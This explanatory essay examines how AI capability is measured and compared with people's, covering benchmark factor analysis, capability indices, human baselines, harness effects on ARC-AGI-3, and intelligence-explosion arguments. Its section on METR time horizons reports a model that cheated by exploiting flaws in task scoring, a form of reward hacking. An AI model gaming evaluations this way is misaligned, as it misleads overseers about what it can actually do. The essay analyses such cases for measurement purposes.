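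In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that one component, general capability, accounts for about half the variation in models' benchmark scores. Models score high on a second component if they do well at long computer-based jobs and badly at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest scorers on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. Epoch AI thinks this reflects Anthropic's focus on AI that can write software with little supervision. The second component was only borderline significant, but it suggests that developers can improve some abilities more than others.

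The number of factors isn't settled. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three, roughly for comprehension, predicting text and reasoning, which accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation. The *ADELE technical blog* cites the conflict between this result and Ilić and Gignac's as a sign that AI studies don't yet meet the conditions for factor analysis. One condition is a set of tests varied enough to cover most aspects of intelligence. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people.

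### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI uses the common factor to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. New benchmarks soon become too easy for the best models, so the newest and oldest models have often taken few of the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a way around this. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

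score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. If C equals D, the model scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

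WinoGrande, a set of common-sense language puzzles, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4, OpenAI's model from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, so the formula predicts a score of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)), or about 83%. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which gives about 93%. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and the same slope, GPT-5 would score 50% and GPT-4 about 26%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 percentage points on the easy test and 24 on the hard one. The formula predicts scores on whole benchmarks, while psychologists use a similar curve for the chance that someone answers a single exam question correctly.

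Ho and colleagues chose WinoGrande's round numbers. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so someone has to decide where zero is and how big a unit is. For the published index, which has no maximum, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It puts GPT-4 at about 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at about 162. GPT-5's score is about 1.7 times GPT-4's on the original scale but only 1.2 times on the index, so "twice as capable" has no more meaning here than "twice as intelligent" does with IQ.

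One advantage of the index over IQ is that a model's score can keep rising without a population to rank it against, as long as some benchmarks remain hard for it. The size of each increase still depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures what a model can do, but theirs accounts for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors show some specialisation, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index even if it is very capable in its own field.

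### A test based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which is based on a century of factor analysis of human tests. The theory puts general ability, or g, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow ones at the bottom. The paper adapts human tests for ten broad abilities and makes each worth 10% of the total score.

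| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

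GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories, such as remembering a conversation from the day before. Few people without a brain injury would show such a contrast. Developers partly hide the gap by letting models process a lot of text at once, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to using working memory in place of long-term memory. They say this becomes inefficient and fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience.

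The total depends heavily on the weights. If storing memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would fall from 57% to about 44%. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, GPT-5 would score zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and they recommend publishing the whole profile because a system that scores 90% overall could still have no long-term memory. Their website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the results don't describe newer systems.

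The test also has a ceiling, so a machine that proved new theorems every day would get the same 10% for mathematics as GPT-5. The test can therefore measure whether AI has reached a human standard, but not how far it has gone beyond one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the test for stating exactly which humans it uses as the standard. It also points out that the psychological theory is independent of AI, but the choices of weights and test adaptations are not.

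A list of abilities based on differences between people may be incomplete for machines. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if test takers vary in it, so human tests may leave out something that nearly everyone can do and a machine can't. The ADELE technical blog suggests that AI may need different tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults.

### Whether the common factor is only scale

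Reading ability and shoe size correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15 because older children read better and have bigger feet, not because one general ability produces both. Language models' test scores might share a common factor for a similar reason. Newer models tend to be larger and to have more training data, and they improve at almost everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* makes the same point about tests whose results span many years.

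With the children, we could check by comparing only those of the same age. Krakauer similarly subtracted the improvement expected from each model's release date. The first component fell from 90% to 77%, which is still very large. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, controlled for model size, measured by the number of adjustable values in each model. The average correlation among 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

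Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns's own analysis adjusts for size and also relates scores to ability with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Its two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. The split seems to come from the curve, because using the curve without adjusting for size gave 41% and 37%. Size also accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in the original dominant factor, so it is an important part of the explanation but probably not all of it.

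What remains could still have causes other than a general ability. Models with the same number of adjustable values can still differ in scale, because developers can train one for longer or on more text. Different companies also use much of the same text from the internet. And unlike the people Spearman tested, the models are designed to do well on the tests, because companies all try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks.

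Epoch AI describes two explanations that predict nearly the same benchmark scores. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. The "contingent" explanation is that models have many separate abilities and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The difference matters for Patel's argument, because training a machine to code could unintentionally make it better at politics only if the deep explanation is right. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's success with coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

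### Two factors and no shared scale

Even if people and language models each have a general factor, we might not be able to put a person and a model on the same scale. Here are some invented scores on two tests.

| | Knowledge quiz | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30 | 80 |
| Ben | 40 | 90 |
| Model X | 80 | 40 |
| Model Y | 90 | 50 |

Ben beats Anna on both tests and Y beats X on both, so a single scale can rank each pair. But across all four, the two tests correlate at about −0.9. Whether Ben or Y ranks higher depends on how much each test counts.

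Real results have a similar pattern. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, added nine groups of humans, from average people to committees of experts, to the data. Most people do almost perfectly on some abstract and visual puzzles but no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so a single index can't reproduce both results. To get a single scale that included people, the lab had to leave out eight benchmarks that humans find easy, the ones on which people had the clearest advantage.

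A version with four separate abilities predicted held-back scores much better than the single index did. The four abilities corresponded roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long computer-based jobs and older question-answering tests. The best models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge but below the experts on abstract puzzles.

The details are less certain, because the researchers had only 6% of the possible scores and needed strong assumptions to fill the gaps. They assumed, for example, that experts are at least as good as skilled non-experts at every ability. Even so, their ten runs differed in where they placed the human groups. The best models had probably passed average people on abstract puzzles in six runs, but not in the other four. The data are good enough to reject a single scale for all these tests, but not to show exactly where people stand on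 the other scales.

### Experiments that could settle it

To test for a general ability in machines, researchers could make several copies of one model, train each on a different subject with the same amount of data and computation, and then test every copy on all the subjects. This experiment would be impossible with people. The copies would be the same size and age, so scale couldn't explain the results. If the copy that studied programming improved almost as much at negotiation as the copy that studied negotiation, that would be strong evidence for a deep general ability. If each copy improved only at its own subject, the common factor would mostly reflect developers' habit of working on all the subjects at once.

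Epoch AI suggests an easier method, which is to find a benchmark for an unusual task that no model was trained on and see whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks count as unusual.

Finding a shared scale would take another kind of study, in which many people and many models answered the same questions under the same conditions. The scale would work if a person and a machine with the same overall score also had the same chance of getting each question right. That condition clearly fails for a test that mixes visual puzzles with graduate-level science, but it might hold within a narrower field. Chess already has a rating system that covers both people and programs, because they can play each other.

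## What comparisons between people and machines have shown

When a person plays chess against a program, both sides face the same board and rules. Most comparisons between people and machines are less direct. Researchers give a test to some people and to an AI system, often at different times and under different rules, and compare the scores. If the machine scores higher, people will probably call it superhuman.

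To show that a machine surpasses people in some ability, a comparison has to specify which people the machine beat and give both sides comparable conditions, such as similar time, tools and instructions. The tasks have to measure that ability, and the scoring has to accept right answers. There also has to be some reason to expect the same result on tasks outside the test.

A weak comparison group can make a machine look impressive. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) describes a study that gave ChatGPT 195 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer the public. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to be good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors' answers. But doctors replying to strangers on Reddit probably write shorter and more careless answers than they would give their own patients. The study shows that ChatGPT wrote better forum posts than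 these doctors did, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT gives better medical advice than doctors do.

### Superhuman reading scores

Language researchers learned about these problems early. SuperGLUE, a benchmark from 2019, tests how well a system understands English with ten tasks. The best systems soon beat the human score on six of them. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) looked at where the human scores came from.

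On most of the tasks, people answered a sample of only 100 questions, while the systems answered the whole test. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the sample was about 3% of the test. People scored 89%, and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. A score of 89% on 100 questions has a margin of sampling error of about six points either way, so the system's 3.4-point lead might have been due to chance.

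Different research teams measured the human scores, and they took a majority vote of people's answers on most tasks but an average on one. Suppose that five people each get 80% of the questions right and make their mistakes independently. Their average score is 80%, but their majority vote is right about 94% of the time, so a machine that scored 90% would beat the average and lose to the vote. Pay also varied, and one task paid $3.60 an hour, which probably didn't encourage much effort.

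Some of the official answers were wrong. One passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer to whether it's bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. A careful reader is marked wrong on this question, so a system that has picked up the quirks of the data might score higher. Systems can also succeed without doing the task. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, programs did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence, because the workers who wrote the examples had used words in the second that hinted at the answer. Declerck and colleagues also cite a system whose accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

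Some researchers concluded that the tests used to compare language models with people were too flawed to provide real evidence that the models were superhuman or to show that people were still better.

### What a failure can hide

Unfair conditions can also make a machine look worse than it is. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to know that unsupported things fall. They still drop their toys, apparently because they can't control their hands well.

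Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, discusses image-recognition programs that had to choose labels from a fixed list with no entry for meaningless patterns. Some of them labelled one such pattern, made of bars and swirls, "crossword puzzle", which looks like a ridiculous mistake. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from the same kind of list, the people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

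Other failures remain even when the test is fair. Image programs of that period couldn't reliably learn to classify two shapes as the same or different, a task people find trivial. People and programs both chose between two labels, and poor human eyesight couldn't explain why people did better, so the failure probably reflected a real limit on what those programs could learn.

A program that beats the best players at a fast video game may see the whole map at once and react faster than any human could, so its win is weak evidence that it plans better than they do.

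### Choosing the humans

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), proposes testing people and machines with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The people would be a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social understanding, the result would be the percentage of the sample that the machine beats. A machine could score above 99% of the sample on all ten and still be worse than leading experts, because a representative sample of a thousand adults would include few if any such experts. Burnell and colleagues accept that even this result would need further scrutiny. They also found that good tests are scarce for learning, attention and social understanding, so nobody can yet score a machine on all ten faculties.

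*TasteVal* (2026) is designed for a much harder comparison, between machines and experts who plan experiments. The 24 researchers recruited had experience directly related to the tasks and were paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. People and machines get the same computing budget and the same AI assistant to write their code, but the people can't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempt each task, and only the best attempt counts. Beating this baseline would be strong evidence that a machine has expert-level skill, at least on those tasks.

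*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for comparing machines with the whole world's population. It rates a task's difficulty as −log(*p*), where *p* is the share of people in the world who could do the task. In base 10, a task that one person in ten can do has a difficulty of 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do has a difficulty of 3. Romero and colleagues found that current AI ranks higher on the human scale for knowledge than for other abilities. But no one has tested the world's population, so the scale depends partly on language models' estimates of how everyone would do, based on the results of schoolchildren and other groups.

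Some comparisons assume a human score rather than measuring one. A chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives people 100% on a set of office jobs and on household tasks because its designers chose things that people routinely do. Real office workers make mistakes and miss deadlines, so the chart probably exaggerates people's lead over AI.

### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the ARC-AGI benchmarks that grew out of Chollet's work, consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, when the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game.

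| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect from retaining reasoning and compressing histories with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With both settings on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

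ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the right one for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% from a different harness with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's Standard score, which was 62.7%.

The Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because a human player doesn't lose their train of thought after every move. A person who did would presumably score badly too. In Firestone's terms, much of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% looks like a limit on performance. But someone had to build the extra software, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage without it.

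The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, it was the median number of actions used by the people who completed that level. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines learned to finish the games. In OpenAI's announcement, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, described the result as "effectively reaching human parity".

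Astra learned these games in fewer moves than a typical member of the public who succeeded at them. No one compared it with people who are exceptionally good at puzzles. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it points out that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Time horizons when a model cheats

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often a model succeeds at each one. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a falling curve to the success rates, and the point where it crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

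In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The difference came from how METR counted runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

How cheating is scored can greatly change a model's measured ability, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks, solves 40 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 40% if the cheated runs count as failures, 57% if they are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first method but within it under the other two.

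Counting cheated runs as failures makes sense for anyone who wants the work done, but it could underestimate a model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task without cheating. The higher figures are also uncertain, since METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its present tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The safest reading is that Sol could handle many software tasks that take a skilled person a full working day, and that its upper limit is unknown.

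The horizon also depends on which people's times are used. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a website of mathematical programming problems. Its main reference group is the five fastest human solvers, but it also recalculates the horizon for other numbers of solvers. If a problem takes the fastest people one hour and a typical solver five, the same model could have a horizon of one hour or five. Some of the fastest solvers may also have used AI, so their times may not show how fast people work without it.

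### Faulty questions and full marks

SWE-bench measures whether a model can repair faults in real software, using automatic tests to check each repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of one version, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 of the 500 problems in the full set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, so a perfect programmer could lose 16 points or more for correct work. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise their scores. These opposing errors make the total score an unreliable measure of a model's ability. An audit of another version of SWE-bench also found many faulty tasks.

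Epoch AI's FrontierMath also had serious errors, and a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of its problems. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest level, solving all but one of its 43 problems.

The FrontierMath results are among the best evidence that a machine can exceed individual experts. The problems come from several specialised areas of research mathematics, and probably no single mathematician could solve nearly all of them in a reasonable time. But each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, and someone else has already decided that it is worth solving. Mathematicians also have to choose good questions, which FrontierMath doesn't measure. The benchmark also can no longer separate the best models, because their scores are close to the maximum.

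### Finishing the whole job

Few problems in office work have a single right answer. OSWorld 2.0 tests AI agents on jobs done through ordinary computer programs, and the results are very different depending on whether agents get credit for partly finished jobs.

Suppose each job has 20 steps and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, independently. If it gets partial credit for each correct step, it scores 95% on average, but it completes only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the jobs without a mistake. If it improved to 99% a step, its partial-credit score would rise by 4 points, while the share of jobs completed without a mistake would more than double, to about 82%.

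Scoring an agent only on whether it completes the whole task can mislead, and so can giving it credit for each correct step. An agent that fills in nineteen fields of a form correctly and leaves out the twentieth has still saved someone a lot of work, if that person can easily find the gap. But if the agent has paid the wrong supplier, the nineteen correct steps are of little use. People make mistakes too, but they often notice and fix them before handing the work over, so a fair comparison would have people do the same jobs and score them in both ways.

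### The Go programs that amateurs can beat

Programs have been stronger than professional Go players since AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of AlphaGo's strongest successors. Their program won nearly all its games against KataGo, even though ordinary amateurs could beat it.

An opposing program's most successful method against KataGo, a Go program, was to get it to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save its stones. A strong amateur could learn the method and use it to beat top programs without computer help during the game. Several programs trained by different people shared the weakness.

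Researchers then tried to defend KataGo by training it on examples of the attack, putting it through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and trying a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but each time the researchers could train a new attacker that found another way to win.

These results show that average ability and worst-case ability can be very far apart. KataGo is still superhuman in the sense that it will almost certainly beat a professional who plays a normal game. If *s*(*x*) is a program's chance of winning against a way of playing *x*, and *p*(*x*) is how often opponents play that way, then its average result is the sum of *p*(*x*) × *s*(*x*) over all ways of playing, and its worst-case result is the lowest value of *s*(*x*). Almost nobody surrounds a ring of stones like this by accident, so *p*(*x*) is close to zero and the weakness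 barely affects the average. But an opponent who knows about the weakness can use it in every game.

People also have weaknesses that opponents can exploit, but a professional who lost a huge group this way would watch for it in the next game. KataGo doesn't learn between games unless someone retrains it, and every copy has the same weakness. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss similar failures in image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a change too small for people to see. They cite experiments in which the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the image that people don't notice, but the wrong label is still a problem in practical uses such as security cameras.

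An AI and a person can have similar ratings in programming contests but somewhat different patterns of results. *ALE-Bench* (2025) found that an OpenAI model had earned a rating comparable to that of some strong human contestants. The model did exceptionally well on 5% of problems, compared with 4% for people with similar ratings, and it typically did better in short contests than in long ones.

Whether average or worst-case performance matters more depends on the use. A chemist who wants ideas for new compounds can throw away the bad ones, so a high average is enough. A bank that uses AI to approve payments has to consider the worst case, because criminals will look for the AI's mistakes and exploit them as often as they can.

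### Where machines stand at the end of 2026

The evidence that AI outperforms experts is strongest on well-defined tasks whose results a computer can check. These include normal play at chess and Go, factual knowledge across many subjects, and probably mathematics problems with a known answer. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Romero and colleagues put specialists at about 70% and the leading models of the time at 85–88%, and models have improved since then. These results are fairly reliable because several kinds of test agree and the machines' leads are too large for small differences in conditions to explain.

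Unfamiliar puzzles belong a step lower. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result supports a claim about typical adults, but not one about experts.

People and machines are more closely matched on larger, messier work. Each task in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) was to build an AI agent for a business user, who could answer questions about what the business needed. Two people attempted each task with a flexible limit of four hours. They could use an AI coding assistant based on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the machine's attempts. Neither side was consistently ahead. The machine's average over three attempts was below the better of the two people on most tasks, and on three tasks it did no better than either of them.

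Comparing the machine's average with the better of two people favours the people. Even if the machine and the people were equally good and their results followed the same bell curve, the machine's average would fall short of the better person about 70% of the time, so this finding is compatible with the two being roughly equal. The comparison is also between a machine and people who have AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and here adding a person did not produce a clear and consistent advantage.

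There is less evidence about ordinary jobs. The news site EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test based on economically valuable work, although OpenAI's own definition of AGI refers to such work. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 leads a widely used index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, but that index ranks models against one another, not against people. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, thought GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. This is one person's impression, but it fits the uneven test results.

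Humans are probably still better than machines at physical work, but their lead is shrinking. PYMNTS reports that a Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That was a single repetitive job in a setting that engineers control, and working in an unfamiliar kitchen would be much harder.

Claims that machines can't yet do something deserve less confidence than claims that they can. Later results don't undo a success on a sound test, but a new model or a different harness may turn a failure into a success. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from about 0.5% to at least 62.7% in six months, and part of the remaining gap was due to settings.

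## Will machines pass people across the board?

A fast rise in scores on one benchmark doesn't show whether machines will ever beat people at nearly everything. One reason to think they will is I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, in which machines keep designing better machines. The philosopher David Chalmers broke this argument into premises, which makes it easier to see what a skeptic has to deny.

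### Chalmers's argument in steps

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. What he calls AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
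2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his argument is less dramatic than it sounds. Each premise also assumes that nothing stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. A nuclear war or a ban on research could therefore prevent superintelligence without refuting his argument.

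For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a biological machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Someone could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. The argument doesn't depend on whether a simulated brain would be conscious, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

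The second premise needs an extendible method, which is a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but as Chalmers remarks, people can't make smarter children by improving the process. Simulating a brain more accurately wouldn't make it cleverer either. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Rejecting this premise means believing that human intelligence is at or near the highest level possible, or the highest that people can build, and neither seems likely. In chess and Go, at least, programs kept improving past the level of the best human players.

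The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent designer can create a proportionately more intelligent machine. He suggests this may be the most promising place to attack the argument. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% in the one after, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than the one that designed it, yet even infinitely many generations would end up only about 21% above the starting point, far short of the gap between a person and a mouse.

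Chalmers has a version of the argument that avoids its apparent need for a single scale of intelligence. This version requires one ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and another that tends to rise with it. If better programmers build still better programmers, and these are also better at scientific reasoning, both abilities will grow explosively. Chalmers accepts that each ability must be considered separately, and finds the idea more plausible for doing science than for being happy. This version therefore doesn't establish that machines would surpass people at everything. People could remain better at settling family disputes, for example, if getting better at programming doesn't help a machine do that.

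### More thinking or better thinking

Digital minds have some advantages over people, and these grow as computers improve, with or without an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues list six. An AI can take in several books in seconds, and developers can make it think faster by giving it more computing power. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's. It can move from one computer to another, and its owners can copy it along with everything it has learned. Many copies can also pool what they learn. An AI that had learned to perform surgery could pass all of its experience to a thousand others, which a human surgeon can't do.

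Copies may also become very cheap. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. If that continued, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Most of the six advantages lead to speed or collective superintelligence. A larger working memory comes closest to producing quality superintelligence, because it might let a machine connect more ideas than a person can keep in mind at once.

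Some critics therefore think the word "superintelligence" is misleading, because these machines would do the same kind of thinking as people, only with better equipment. They argue that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time, so people could eventually understand anything. But nobody would live long enough to understand a proof that took 500 years of study, even if they could in principle. A large enough difference in quantity can therefore matter as much as a difference in kind in determining whether machines outperform people.

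Quantity doesn't help with every problem, though. If one attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, five hundred independent attempts would produce at least one success about 99% of the time. But copies of the same model tend to approach problems in similar ways, and if they share a blind spot, five hundred may do no better than one. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows how much a group of near-identical models can gain by working together, since human groups benefit partly from their members' different specialities.

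Genewein and colleagues also discuss the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from one of them, Alexander Lerchner. It holds that today's models learn mainly from ideas people have already put into words, so they may be able to recombine those ideas but not form fundamentally new ones. The group thinks it highly improbable that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. That may be true, but no person of that time could have done it alone either. The theory took more than two centuries of work by many people who could run experiments. The example is a better reason to think that machines will need to experiment than that they can't form new ideas.

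### When improvement feeds on itself

A single equation can show the difference between steady progress and an explosion. Let *A* be the ability of machines that work on improving machines:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

The left side is how fast ability grows, *k* is a constant, and *r* measures how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. If *r* is 1, machines with twice the ability improve twice as fast, so ability grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. If *r* is below 1, that percentage shrinks over time. If *r* is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and ability in the equation becomes infinite on a definite date.

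The table starts with an ability of 1 and growth of 10% a year.

| | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 9.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| *r* = 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| *r* = 2 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

If *r* is 2, ability would become infinite after 10 years, though physical limits would stop any real machine before then. If *r* is 0.5, ability still quadruples in 20 years, so machines could pass people at everything without an explosion. An explosion would affect how soon machines passed people and how much warning people got.

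*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an explosion might not happen even if machines did all the research, because *r* could still be below 1. I. J. Good had thought it would "unquestionably" happen. In the paper's model, *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, which is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model to a given level. Two effects add up to *r*. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps with research.

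To take invented numbers, if past discoveries contribute 0.5 and AI contributes 0.4, *r* is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful and contributes 0.6, *r* is 1.1 and growth speeds up. The calculation holds human labour and computing power fixed, so acceleration from buying more chips doesn't count as self-sustaining.

### Whether good ideas are running out

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that people who expect an intelligence explosion assume, without enough evidence, that intelligence will grow extremely fast for a very long time. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model of world population, which predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Population growth had been accelerating,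 but then it slowed.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because people find the easiest ones first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry kept doubling the power of its hardware about every two years, but its research productivity fell eighteenfold, so it needed far more people and money to keep up that pace.

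These are good reasons to expect a low *r* when people do the research. But better AI could produce more AI researchers, while better drugs don't produce more chemists. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, there would be enough to run 18 times as many AI researchers in about 15 months. Training that many more people would take far longer.

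Suppose ideas get harder to find, so that *r* would be only 0.5 with a fixed number of researchers. If the number of AI researchers instead grew in proportion to *A*, *r* would rise by 1, to 1.5. Diminishing returns therefore don't rule out an explosion. But researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If that didn't grow too, many of the new researchers would be waiting for results, and *r* would be lower.

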